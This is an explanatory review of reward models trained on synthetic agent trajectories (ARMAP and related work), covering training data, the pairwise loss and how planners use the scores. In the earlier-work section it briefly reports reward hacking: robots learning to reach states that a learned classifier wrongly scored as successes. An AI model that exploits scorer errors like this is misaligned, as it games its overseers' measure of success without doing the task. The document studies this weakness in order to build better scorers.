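# Reward models learned from agent trajectories without human labels, and their use in planning

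## Why score an agent's trajectory, and where the labels come from

A reward model for agents is a model trained to read an instruction and the record of an attempt to carry it out, then give a numerical score for how well the attempt succeeded. The agents here are language models that act in an environment, such as a shopping site or a simulated laboratory, and see the result of each action before choosing the next. The score helps choose among several attempts or guide a search for a better one. Having people judge long attempts is slow and expensive, and most real tasks have no automatic test of success, so much of the research is about training reward models without human labels.

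### A shopping task

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example from its training data. A shopper wants two long-lasting Bluetooth speaker units for a soundbar, with 4-ohm impedance and 6 watts of power, for less than $50. In one attempt, the agent buys a $28.36 pair listed as 4 ohm and 6W. In another, it writes that a $42.66 pair matches on impedance, power and price, then buys it. That product comes in 10, 15 and 20 watts, and the agent bought the 20-watt version.

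Checking the final page against the conditions in the instruction is enough to spot a wrong purchase in a few seconds. Making the right purchase takes more work because the agent has to write a search query, pick a product from the results, open it, set the options, and go back if nothing fits. A poor first query can keep the agent from finding the right product.

The task runs in WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products from Amazon (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Human experts, the best seven of 13 trained crowd workers, met every condition in 59.6% of attempts and took about 11 steps per attempt. The best agent of 2022 did so in about 29%.

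Yao and colleagues also measured how much a perfect scorer would help. For a given search query, they tried every result with every combination of options and used the environment's hidden reward to pick the best. A simple rule that searches for the instruction text and buys the first result succeeds 9.6% of the time. Perfect choosing with the same query raised success to 85.4%. With the human experts' last queries, it gave 87.8%. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in choosing, and a very simple searcher with a perfect scorer beat the human experts. But the procedure takes hundreds or thousands of steps per purchase and needs the true reward, which no real shopper has. A learned score can substitute for that reward, but its mistakes reduce the gains.

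### Terms and notation

The policy is the model that chooses the agent's actions. Chen and colleagues describe its task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formal model of acting on incomplete information. It consists of sets of instructions X, environment states S, actions A and observations O, and a transition function T that gives the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never receives the state itself. On WebShop, the state includes the whole catalogue and a hidden list of attributes for each product, but the agent gets only one page at a time.

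An attempt at instruction x begins with an observation o₀. The policy picks an action a₁, the environment changes and returns o₁, and so on until the agent stops. The trajectory is the full record:

h = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ)

It holds n actions and n + 1 observations. The reward model is a function of the instruction and this record:

r = R(x, h)

Yao and colleagues list a reward function as part of the process, but Chen and colleagues omit it because the purpose of their method is to supply one. The predicted score r is therefore separate from the true reward (whether the agent really did what the instruction required), and the notation doesn't guarantee that they match.

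R also has no access to the state. If the agent never opened a product's description, the description is missing from h and cannot affect the score, even when it determines whether the purchase was right.

### Three ways to get a score

A programmed checker is a test that people write in advance and that reads the environment's state. WebShop's works like this:

r = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes required + options required + 1)

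Suppose the speaker instruction encodes one attribute (long-lasting), one option (4 ohm, 6W) and the price limit, and that both products have the attribute and are of the right type. The correct purchase then scores 3/3. The 20-watt pair misses the option and scores 2/3, which is a failure because WebShop counts only a full score of 1 as success. The type factor stops an agent from earning credit for an obviously wrong type of product. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, can share the attribute "cruelty-free" and the same pack size.

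Checkers like these give exact results for what they test, but they need information that exists only inside the environment. When Yao and colleagues ran their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, they had to score the episodes by hand.

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the instruction and the trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built two versions for agents that operate websites and phones. One gives the screenshots directly to GPT-4V, which handles both images and text. The other uses a smaller model to describe each screenshot in words and a text-only model to reach a verdict from the descriptions, which costs less and leaves a record that people can read. In most of their experiments, the judge received only the last screenshot and the list of actions,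 because earlier screenshots had not improved its verdicts in preliminary tests.

A trained reward model is fitted specifically to score trajectories. Chen and colleagues start from VILA, an open model for images and text with 3 billion parameters, and add a layer that turns its internal representation of the trajectory into a single number. The result is about a twentieth the size of the 70-billion-parameter model that they tried as a prompted judge. However, training it requires examples of success and failure for each environment, which a person or an automated process has to produce.

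Scorers also differ in how often they give a score. An outcome score covers the whole trajectory, while a process score covers each step, or the trajectory so far. Pan and colleagues write both as a list of numbers, one per step. For an outcome score, every entry is 0 except the last, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a process score, a step gets 1 if it completes the task, a value of zero or more if it makes progress, and a negative value if it contributes nothing. Process scores show where an attempt went wrong, but they require a judgement at every step, and it is often unclear whether an unfinished attempt is on track to succeed. For example, a search that found nothing may have been wasted, or it may have led the agent to a better query.

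### What "without human labels" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and they leave people with quite different amounts of work.

In ARMAP, language models write the examples. One model proposes an instruction, an agent attempts it, a model rewrites the instruction to fit what the agent did, and altering the actions produces a matching failed trajectory. Nobody grades the trajectories, but people built the environment and wrote the prompts, which contain a good deal of information. The ScienceWorld prompts list the rooms and the available actions and include sample tasks, such as mixing green paint or working out whether tallness is a dominant trait in pea plants. These samples show the generating model what tasks look like before it invents any. The labels also depend on how well the model interprets the trajectory, because a "success" is an attempt that a language model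 matched with an instruction, and no independent test confirms it.

Labels can also come from a reward programmed into the environment. An agent makes many attempts, that program scores each one, and the scored attempts become training data. These labels are more trustworthy, but they still depend on human work done beforehand. For WebShop, crowd workers wrote 12,087 instructions, and the researchers reviewed the 200 highest-ranked phrases in each product category to select 670 attributes. WebArena, a set of simulated websites that Pan and colleagues use, has 812 human-written instructions, each with a handwritten test. Pan and colleagues argue that this labour limits how closely simulated tasks can match the variety of real ones. A reward model trained on such labels is still useful because it can score new instructions that have no test.

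The last source of labels is a model judge. Pan and colleagues use their judges' verdicts to select good trajectories for training a policy, and the same verdicts could train a reward model. A judge can label tasks that have no checker, such as the iPhone tasks in their study. The judges did need prompts, and the cheaper version also needed 1,263 screenshot descriptions, which GPT-4V drafted and people filtered or corrected. The study also needed human verdicts on 120 Android tasks to measure the judges' accuracy there. A reward model trained on a judge's verdicts will tend to learn the judge's mistakes. Even the best judge agreed with WebArena's own tests on only 82.1% of tasks.

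### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Chen and colleagues base their method on the premise that "in most agent applications, evaluation is easier than generation". They cite two works of theoretical computer science, but neither supports the premise very directly.

Karp (1975), in *On the Computational Complexity of Combinatorial Problems*, showed that either all of a large class of classic problems can be solved in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, or none of them can. These problems are relevant to evaluation because a proposed solution is easy to check. In *P Versus NP*, an essay for general readers, Karp gives the examples of jigsaws and Sudoku, which seem hard to solve but are easy to verify. He adds that most people believe this gap exists, but nobody has proved it.

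The conjecture that P and NP differ remained unproved in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, although AI had produced several related results. In October, Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an influential conjecture about how slow any algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT must be. The new algorithm takes time of roughly exp(n/√log n), which is still vastly slower than checking a solution. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP conjecture, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

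A proof that P and NP differ would have little bearing on reward models. The theory is about worst cases as inputs grow, and it assumes an exact checking procedure that everyone agrees on. A reward model has to learn its procedure from examples, and there is no formal definition of whether an agent did what the shopper meant.

Even in the classical setting, how easy an answer is to check depends on the question. Eurasia Review describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone could add up its length, but showing that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. Agent tasks differ in a similar way. A scorer can check "Buy a 6-watt speaker for under $50" from the final page, but not "Buy the cheapest 6-watt speaker", because the answer depends on products that the agent may never have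 opened. Pan and colleagues open their paper with a request for the cost of the user's latest cancelled order, and a scorer can confirm an answer only if the trajectory shows there was no later cancellation.

The other citation, *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, a 1996 conference talk by Naor, uses "evaluation" to mean computing the probability that a given random process would produce a given item, and "generation" to mean producing items with the right probabilities. Naor described a class of processes for which it is feasible to learn evaluation but not generation. Kearns and colleagues had already found a case where only generation is feasible to learn, so neither task is always easier, and neither involves checking whether an answer is correct.

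A theorem from Xiao (2010), *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, comes closer to supporting ARMAP's premise, though ARMAP does not cite it. Xiao proved that if learning to classify examples is hard for some class of concepts, then learning to generate examples is also hard for some class, possibly a richer one. This result at least concerns learning, and it points in the direction ARMAP needs. But it doesn't show that judging is easy, or that generating is at least as hard as judging within any one task.

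Evidence from actual language models is less encouraging. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks in two forms, writing an answer and picking the right answer from a list. Crowd workers also did the picking, and they judged whether the models' written answers and the datasets' existing human-written answers were correct. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse at picking. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 picked correctly every time when the wrong options were off-topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both conditions.

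This result is easy to overstate. The hypothesis under test was that a model understands less than a person who writes equally well, which can be true even if the model judges better than it writes. The models are also three years old, so the 19% is a poor guide to how a current judge would perform. Near misses still matter for planning, however. A planner collects several attempts at one instruction, usually from one agent, and the failures among them tend to resemble the 20-watt speaker, with the right product and price but one condition wrong. Showing that a scorer can tell a speaker from a sofa therefore doesn't show that it can choose among the attempts a planner collects.

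So the premise has to be justified for each task. It is most plausible when the instruction breaks down into conditions that can be checked in the trajectory, as in most of WebShop, and less plausible when success depends on pages the agent never opened or alternatives it never compared.

### Earlier work

Learned tests for success predate language-model agents. In the late 2010s, several robotics groups trained classifiers on images of the finished state, such as an object in its target position. They used the classifiers' outputs as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They soon found that a robot could learn to reach positions that the classifier wrongly labeled as successful.

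Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models in 2021. They sampled many solutions to school mathematics problems, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier to pick the best solution from a new batch. Math-Shepherd, from late 2023, extended the labels to single steps. A model continues from a given step several times, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Both methods need an answer key, which serves the same purpose as a programmed checker for a website.

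In 2024, Pan and colleagues evaluated web and phone agents without an answer key by prompting a general model to assess them. In 2025, ARMAP used a small trained model as the judge instead.

### The test environments

Six environments supply most of the evidence on these methods.

- **WebShop** requires the agent to find and buy a product that meets several conditions. It gives partial credit.
- **ScienceWorld** is a text simulation of elementary science. The agent moves between rooms such as a kitchen, a foundry and a greenhouse, and carries out tasks like boiling a substance or growing an apple.
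- **ALFWorld** sets household chores in a simulated home, such as putting a pan on the dining table.
- **Game of 24** gives four numbers to combine into 24 by arithmetic. From 3, 5, 7 and 11, one solution is (7 − 3) × (11 − 5). Each calculation counts as an action, and a few lines of code can check the answer.
- **BabyAI** places the agent in a grid of rooms with instructions in a small, artificial subset of English, such as to fetch a key or put one object next to another.
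- **TextCraft** is a text version of crafting in the game Minecraft. The agent receives a target item and a list of recipes, and often has to make intermediate items first.

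## How a reward model is trained from synthetic successes and failures

A reward model needs examples of both success and failure to learn the difference. Agents can easily produce attempts, but a weak agent fails most of its tasks, and without a programmed checker nobody knows which attempts succeeded. ARMAP avoids this problem by changing the instruction to fit the attempt. An agent that set out to buy a red lamp and bought a blue one has failed, but the same trajectory is a success for the instruction "buy a blue lamp".

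### Building a training pair

Chen and colleagues generate their main data with one open model, Llama 3 70B. The model generates each instruction from an observation of the environment and a few sample tasks. After an agent attempts the task, the refined instruction x and the agent's trajectory h⁺ form the positive example. The model then changes some of the actions in h⁺ to produce a failed trajectory h⁻ for the same instruction, so each training example is a triple (x, h⁺, h⁻).

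In one triple from ScienceWorld, the instruction is to find a non-living thing, focus on the jug in the greenhouse, then move the jug to the green box in the kitchen. (An agent uses the command "focus on" to signal which object it has chosen.) In the positive trajectory, the agent looks around the hallway, teleports to the greenhouse, looks around again and focuses on the jug. In the negative trajectory, the agent takes the same first two actions, then connects a painting to the kitchen, which the simulator allows, and tries to connect itself to a bathtub, which the simulator rejects as an unknown action.

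Chen and colleagues give two different accounts of how they make negatives. In their overview, they run the altered actions in the environment and record its responses. In the prompt they print, the model has to write the whole failed trajectory, including the environment's responses. The simulator's error message in the jug example suggests that they ran at least some of the altered actions. If the responses are invented, a classifier could learn to recognise invented responses instead of failure.

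### Hindsight relabelling

The rewriting step has a precedent in hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for tasks where success is so rare that the learner almost never receives a reward. If a robot arm pushes a puck to the wrong spot, the method stores the attempt a second time with that spot as the goal, which gives the learner an example of success.

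*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents and identifies two extra requirements. A model has to work out what a long series of actions achieved, then write a natural request that those actions satisfy. Neither is a problem for the robot, because its goal is a set of coordinates that a program can compare with the puck's position. The robot's relabelled attempts are therefore certain to be successes, whereas a language agent's are successes only if the model has described them correctly.

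Ding, like Andrychowicz and colleagues, uses relabelled attempts to train a policy. ARMAP uses them to train a reward model, so it also needs failures.

Relabelling also limits which instructions the reward model learns about, since they all describe things that agents happened to do. If no agent ever gets an apple tree to bear fruit, the data will contain no successful example of growing an apple. Ding's results suggest that this is a smaller problem than it sounds. Ding sorted WebArena goals into 18 types. The agent's original successes covered 11 of them and the relabelled failures covered 14, though four types still had no examples.

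### The model and its data

Chen and colleagues report these amounts of data for their three main environments. A token is a word or part of a word. The token counts cover both writing the instructions and exploring the environment.

| Environment | Training pairs | Tokens | Tokens per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 2,436 | 6.6 million | 2,728 |
| ScienceWorld | 4,064 | 2.5 million | 625 |
| Game of 24 | 37,885 | 12.8 million | 339 |

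WebShop costs the most per pair because its pages are long and varied. The ALFWorld set has about 1,600 pairs. These costs are low by the standards of language-model training. For comparison, Ding relabelled 3,000 failed WebArena trajectories for $2.98 in 26 minutes.

VILA, the model that Chen and colleagues start from, normally uses its last layer's internal state to predict the next token. The layer they add is linear and turns this state into the score. They could have retrained all 3 billion parameters, but they used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and learn a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is

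W + (α/r)BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. Chen and colleagues set r to 64 and α to 16, so the correction enters at a quarter of its size. If W had 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it would hold about 4.2 million weights, while B and A together would hold about 262,000, a sixteenth as many. Training so few weights saves memory, and it makes a separate correction for each environment practical.

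Heaplax published the adapters on Hugging Face as *ARMAP-RM-LoRA*, with one each for WebShop, ScienceWorld, Game of 24 and ALFWorld. ARMAP is therefore a method for training reward models, and each new environment needs new data and a new adapter.

### The pairwise loss

Training adjusts the adapters and the linear layer to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = −log σ(R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

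The function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

Suppose the reward model scores the correct speaker purchase at 1.2 and the 20-watt purchase at −0.3. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the first trajectory is better is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

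The better the model already separates a pair, the less that pair affects training. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the pair's two rewards has size 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.18 at a difference of 1.5 and 0.007 at a difference of 5. Once the model has learned that connecting a painting to a kitchen is a bad sign, a pair showing that mistake has almost no further effect. In a dataset of 4,000 pairs, far fewer may still affect training after the first pass.

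### Why scores are not comparable across instructions

Take any function c that depends only on the instruction, and add it to every score: R′(x, h) = R(x, h) + c(x). Both trajectories in a pair have the same instruction, so

R′(x, h⁺) − R′(x, h⁻) = R(x, h⁺) + c(x) − R(x, h⁻) − c(x) = R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻)

Adding 10 to both speaker scores gives 11.2 and 9.7, which still differ by 1.5, so the loss does not change. But if a correct purchase for another instruction scores 3, the failed speaker purchase now ranks above it. The training objective does not prevent this. A score of 1.2 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself, and zero does not separate failure from success.

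This does no harm when a planner picks the best of several attempts at one instruction, but it can when a planner uses a fixed score threshold to decide whether an attempt is good enough, or when someone chooses training data by ranking attempts at many instructions together.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how much information the offset carries, using reward models for chat responses. For each prompt, the study estimated the average score from separate reference responses and subtracted it, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. It then kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts. Subtracting the average lowered the mean human rating of the selected responses for all six main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, whereas removing noise should have helped or made no difference. The three models trained only on pairwise preferences lost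 0.15 to 0.33 points.

The loss leaves the offset free, but trained models still learn something useful about quality across prompts. This is probably because one network scores every prompt, and features that mark a good answer to one prompt also tend to mark good answers to others. It isn't guaranteed for any particular model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small models with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average human rating. The version without the term was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (at the larger size, 76.1% against 75.3%) but selected worse responses across prompts. Accuracy within prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether a threshold will work.

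Training on each trajectory separately, with a target of 1 for success and 0 for failure, can determine the offset. Chen and colleagues also tried this, but it gave worse planning results than the pairwise loss.

### Successes that may not be successes

A trajectory is a success under a rewritten instruction only if it meets every part of that instruction. ARMAP's refinement prompt for ScienceWorld probably makes mistakes more likely, because it adds conditions that the trajectory might not meet. In the prompt, Chen and colleagues tell the model to elaborate the task description "by adding more details". Their sample turns "grow an apple" into a task that involves growing several plants and cross-pollinating them.

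Leaving conditions out causes the opposite error. If the speaker instruction had omitted the wattage, the 20-watt pair would have satisfied it, and the trajectory labeled a failure would have been a success. The model has to include enough detail in the instruction to exclude the altered trajectory without requiring anything the original trajectory didn't do.

The positive trajectory in the jug example appears to be an unfinished attempt. The instruction ends with moving the jug to the green box in the kitchen, but the printed trajectory stops once the agent has focused on the jug. Chen and colleagues may have cut the final steps to save space.

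The pairwise loss is fairly robust to this kind of mistake because only the order has to be right, and an agent that found the jug got further than one that tried to wire itself to a bathtub. But a high score then means "further along than the alternative" instead of "done". The order is reversed only if the positive trajectory fails and the negative one succeeds, which should be much rarer than either error alone. Consistent errors do more damage than scattered ones. If agents often stop before the last step and the rewriting model often overlooks it, the reward model will learn to give high scores to trajectories that stop early.

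Ding had three annotators judge samples of relabelled WebArena trajectories to measure how often rewritten instructions misdescribe the trajectory. In Ding's full method, a model writes the new goal and rates its own confidence, and a different model has to agree that the trajectory satisfies the goal. The annotators rejected 2.9% of the goals that passed. They rejected 5.9% with one judge and 4.4% with the same model judging twice, so a second judgement helped more when it came from a different model. Without any confidence threshold, they rejected 15.0%. ARMAP has no such threshold, so 15% is the closest available guide to its error rate, although the tasks, models and prompts all differ. Filtering also discards good data, as the annotators considered 38.7% of the WebArena relabellings it removed valid.

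*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a more direct test: running the agent again on the rewritten task. About half of the trajectories that had originally failed then passed. This suggests that a plausible description is often not a task that the agent reliably completes. The rewritten tasks that failed weren't necessarily wrong, because an agent can fail on a second run at something it managed the first time.

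The difficulty grows with the length of the trajectory and with how much the model doesn't know about the environment. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) names both as causes of inaccurate instructions. *OS-Genesis* (2024), which also derives tasks from what agents did while exploring, does not assume success. It uses GPT-4o to grade each resulting trajectory from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence. This catches unfinished attempts, but the labels are then subject to the errors of a prompted judge.

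### Failures that are too easy, or not failures

Altering a trajectory doesn't guarantee that it fails. An agent on WebShop can use a different search query and still buy the right product, and many Game of 24 puzzles have more than one solution. Chen and colleagues tell the model that the new trajectory "should not meet all requirements of the task description", but they don't report checking whether it fails.

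Most altered trajectories probably do fail, but the greater risk is that they fail too obviously. No sensible task in ScienceWorld involves connecting a painting to a kitchen, so a classifier can reject that trajectory without reading the instruction. The printed Game of 24 example has a similar weakness. From 12, 10, 8 and 4, the negative trajectory computes 10 − 12 = −2 and 8 ÷ 4 = 2, then gives −2 × 2 as 4 instead of −4. Neither result is 24, so a classifier could get this pair right just by checking the final number. The speaker pair is much better, because buying a 20-watt speaker is wrong only because the instruction requires 6 watts.

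There is some evidence that the trained model learned more than these shortcuts. In one Game of 24 example from Chen and colleagues, it rejects an attempt that reaches 24 by using an 8 twice. They chose the example, however, so it doesn't show how often the model catches such errors.

Reward models for chat are known to give higher scores for cues unrelated to the prompt, such as length and an agreeable tone. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, counter this by training a second network to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer alone. A poor reconstruction suggests that the answer probably has little to do with what the user wanted, so they use the reconstruction error as an extra signal in training the reward model. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. A simpler test for ARMAP would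 be to hide the instruction and measure how often the reward model still prefers the positive trajectory. A result far above 50% would mean that many pairs can be ranked correctly without knowing the task.

Later work has produced harder failures in several ways. In *UI-Genie*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model for phone agents on successful trajectories that they damage using rules. They cut some short, replace parts of others with actions from a different task in the same app, and add needless steps after the task is complete. Cutting trajectories short teaches the model to reject the fault in ARMAP's jug example. Counting trajectories with added steps as failures is more debatable, since the task was already complete. Xiao and colleagues also train a first version of the reward model and add the wrong actions it accepts to the training data, which directly addresses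 the problem that easy pairs soon stop affecting the loss. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026) extends the approach with separate easy, moderate and hard negatives. The hard ones are actions that look plausible on the screen but break a rule of the interface.

Another solution is to keep the trajectory and change the instruction. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a model reads a successful segment of computer use and writes an instruction that would make sense on the same screens but that the segment does not fulfil. The model also explains the mismatch and names the step where it first becomes clear. The same recording can appear as a success with one instruction and a failure with another, so a reward model can't infer the label from odd actions or invented observations in the recording. Such pairs would also help with the offset if a loss compared them directly, because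 c(x) doesn't cancel when the two instructions differ. But the researchers checked the pairs by hand and kept only the good ones, which brings back some of the human work that synthetic data was meant to avoid.

Researchers can partly measure whether synthetic failures resemble real ones. *Aegis* (2025) inserted 14 kinds of error into the work of teams of agents and compared the resulting text with two collections of real failures. The average distance from its data to a real collection was 0.521, close to the 0.490 between the two real collections. This suggests that the synthetic failures resemble real ones in subject matter and wording, but it is weak evidence about their difficulty, because a speaker with the wrong wattage and one with the right wattage would also be very close on such a measure.

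### The missing accuracy figure

Chen and colleagues do not report how often their reward model ranks held-out pairs correctly. They judge it by how much it improves the agents' results, which also depend on the agent and the planner. If the reward model improves a planner's results only slightly, it may have ranked the attempts badly, or none of the attempts may have been good. The model also trains for ten passes over the ScienceWorld data, enough that it may have memorised some of the pairs, and held-out accuracy would help show whether it did.

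The choice of training checkpoint adds to the uncertainty. On WebShop, Chen and colleagues use the reward model after 1,100 training steps for best-of-N but after 1,200 steps for Reflexion and Monte Carlo tree search, and they give no reason. If they chose the checkpoints based on benchmark scores, the reported gains are probably a little too high.

Accuracy on held-out synthetic pairs is only partial evidence of how well a reward model judges live runs, as the UI-Genie evaluation shows. Xiao and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted trajectories that are real successes with the share of real successes that the model accepts. Their model scores 82.1 on whole trajectories, against 74.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, they made most of the failed test trajectories with the same kinds of damage they used in training, which favours their model over one that never saw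 such examples. The test includes 100 attempts from live runs, but they give no separate score for those.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that relies much less on artificially damaged trajectories. About 70% of its trajectories come from ordinary runs by various models, and the better and worse attempts in most categories have nearly the same average length. Several models checked the labels, and people audited a sample. On 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories, the best evaluator chose correctly 70.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model that outputs a single score, as ARMAP's does, reached 69.2%. These were general-purpose models, and a reward model trained in one environment might do considerably better there.

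The equivalent test would have been easy to run for ARMAP, because WebShop and ScienceWorld both have programmed checkers, which Chen and colleagues already used to score their agents. They could have collected ten ordinary attempts at each instruction and counted how often the reward model ranked a real success above a real failure.

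## How planners use the score

A planner is a procedure that uses scores to choose or build a trajectory. Some planners only compare finished attempts at the same instruction. Others check a score against a fixed threshold, add it to another number, or need scores for unfinished attempts. A reward model can therefore be good enough for one planner and misleading for another.

### Best-of-N

The agent makes N separate attempts at an instruction, the reward model scores each one, and the planner keeps the attempt with the highest score. Chen and colleagues allow up to 10 attempts on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and up to 100 on Game of 24.

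The possible gain is large because agents are inconsistent over many steps. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes 80% of its decisions correctly. If it can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 10-step task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 68% of the time, so choosing among them with a perfect scorer would raise the success rate from 11% to 68%. The real gain is smaller because real attempts aren't independent. An agent that misreads an instruction once will often misread it again.

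Best-of-N only requires that the best complete attempt get the highest score. The pairwise loss leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores for each instruction, but this is harmless because it shifts all attempts at that instruction equally. If every attempt failed, best-of-N still returns the one with the highest score, and the ranking can't be used to detect this.

### Reflexion

In Reflexion, the agent attempts the task, writes a criticism of its attempt, and tries again with the criticism in its prompt. Chen and colleagues stop when an attempt's score passes a threshold, or after 10 attempts. If none passes, they return the last attempt on WebShop and Game of 24, but the first on ScienceWorld.

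The absolute level of the score matters because of the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the planner accepts the first attempt whatever its quality, and if it is too high, the planner uses all ten attempts and then ignores their scores. The offset is also a problem here, because a threshold that suits one instruction may accept failures on another.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold separately for different tasks and models, which could mean a dozen thresholds for their four agents and three main environments. They don't say what data they used to tune them. A threshold would naturally be tuned on attempts whose true reward is known. If those attempts came from the test tasks, the Reflexion results benefit from information that an agent would not have on a new task. The choice between returning the first and last attempt may have the same problem. Returning the first makes sense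 if later attempts on ScienceWorld tended to be worse, but someone would need true rewards to know that. Returning the highest-scoring of the ten attempts would have required only a ranking.

A threshold is easier to justify when the score is a probability. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar planner on database queries and mathematics programs. The score is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a program is correct. The planner stops when this probability passes 0.99, when it has not improved for three rounds, or after 10 rounds. The second rule only requires comparing attempts at the same problem, so it would also work with ARMAP's scores.

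Reflexion also requires more of the agent than best-of-N does. ARMAP's reward model outputs a single number with no explanation, so the agent has to work out what went wrong from the trajectory. Chen and colleagues suspect that their weaker agents gained less from Reflexion because they were poor at learning from their own mistakes.

### Beam search

Beam search builds several trajectories at once and drops the worst ones at every step. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, use it with a trained reward model of 8 billion parameters. It has two settings, W₁ and W₂:

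1. The agent proposes W₁ × W₂ opening actions.
2. The reward model scores the partial trajectory that each action produces.
3. The planner keeps the W₁ partial trajectories with the highest scores.
4. The agent proposes W₂ next actions for each of these, which again gives W₁ × W₂ candidates, and the planner returns to step 2 until all the trajectories it has kept are finished.

With both settings at 5, the planner considers 25 candidates at every step and keeps five.

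Beam search has to score unfinished trajectories, and it can't undo its mistakes because it never returns to a trajectory it has dropped. The most useful score therefore predicts how an attempt will end, which can differ a lot from how much the agent has done so far. For example, one trajectory may have reached the page of a 20-watt speaker while another has gone back to write a better search query. The first looks closer to a purchase, but the second may be more likely to end in the right one.

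Xia and colleagues train their reward model on estimates of this quantity. ARMAP's training pairs are meant to contrast success with failure on a whole task, so they do little to train the model to score a promising beginning above a mediocre ending. Chen and colleagues do not test beam search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch that it neglected earlier. It stores attempts as a tree in which each node is a state and each edge is an action. Xia and colleagues, who use it to generate training data, repeat four stages:

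1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the planner moves to the most promising child, then to that node's most promising child, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. **Expansion.** The agent proposes several actions from that node.
3. **Simulation.** The agent continues each new branch to the end one or more times, and the average final reward becomes the branch's initial value.
4. **Backpropagation.** The planner updates the values and visit counts of all the nodes on the path back to the root.

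During selection, the most promising child is the one with the highest value of

V(child) + c × √(log N(parent) / (1 + N(child)))

V is the estimated value of a node, N is the number of visits to it, and c sets how much the planner favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose a parent has 5 visits and c is 1. A child with a value of 0.6 and 4 visits gets 0.6 + √(1.61/5), or about 1.17. A child with a value of 0.5 and 1 visit gets 0.5 + √(1.61/2), or about 1.40. The planner chooses the second child, despite its lower value, because it has visited that child fewer times.

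This choice depends on the scale of the scores. If all the values were ten times larger, the totals would be about 6.57 and 5.90, and the planner would choose the other child. Doubling every score has no effect on best-of-N, but it makes tree search explore less unless c doubles too. Adding a constant to every child's value makes no difference as long as all the children have values. Xia and colleagues' values lie between 0 and 1 because they are averages of task rewards. ARMAP's scores have no fixed range, so a value of c that suits one reward model may not suit another.

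Tree search can use a reward model that only judges complete trajectories, because its simulations produce complete trajectories. The simulations are slow, but removing them is risky because the model would then have to judge partial trajectories. Chen, White and colleagues considered removing them to save time and found in preliminary tests that language models struggled to evaluate partial programs.

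### Keeping the maximum or the average

Xia and colleagues update a node's value by averaging. If a node has a value of 0.6 after 4 visits, and its two new branches score 0.9 and 0.3, its new value is (4 × 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.3)/6 = 0.6. Chen and colleagues instead record the maximum predicted reward found after taking an action, which in this example would be at least 0.9.

The maximum works well when scores are exact. The planner returns only one trajectory, so a branch with one success and nine failures is as useful as a branch with ten successes, provided the planner can identify the success. With a learned score, however, the highest value is often the one with the largest upward error. Suppose two branches are equally good and each score has a random error that follows a bell curve centered on zero. The average error is then zero on both branches, regardless of the number of attempts, but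 the maximum of 8 scores is too high by 1.42 standard deviations on average, and the maximum of 2 scores by 0.56. The branch with more attempts therefore looks better, and the planner gives it still more attempts. A single false positive also sets the branch's value for the rest of the search, whereas averaging it with nine accurate scores would remove 90% of the error.

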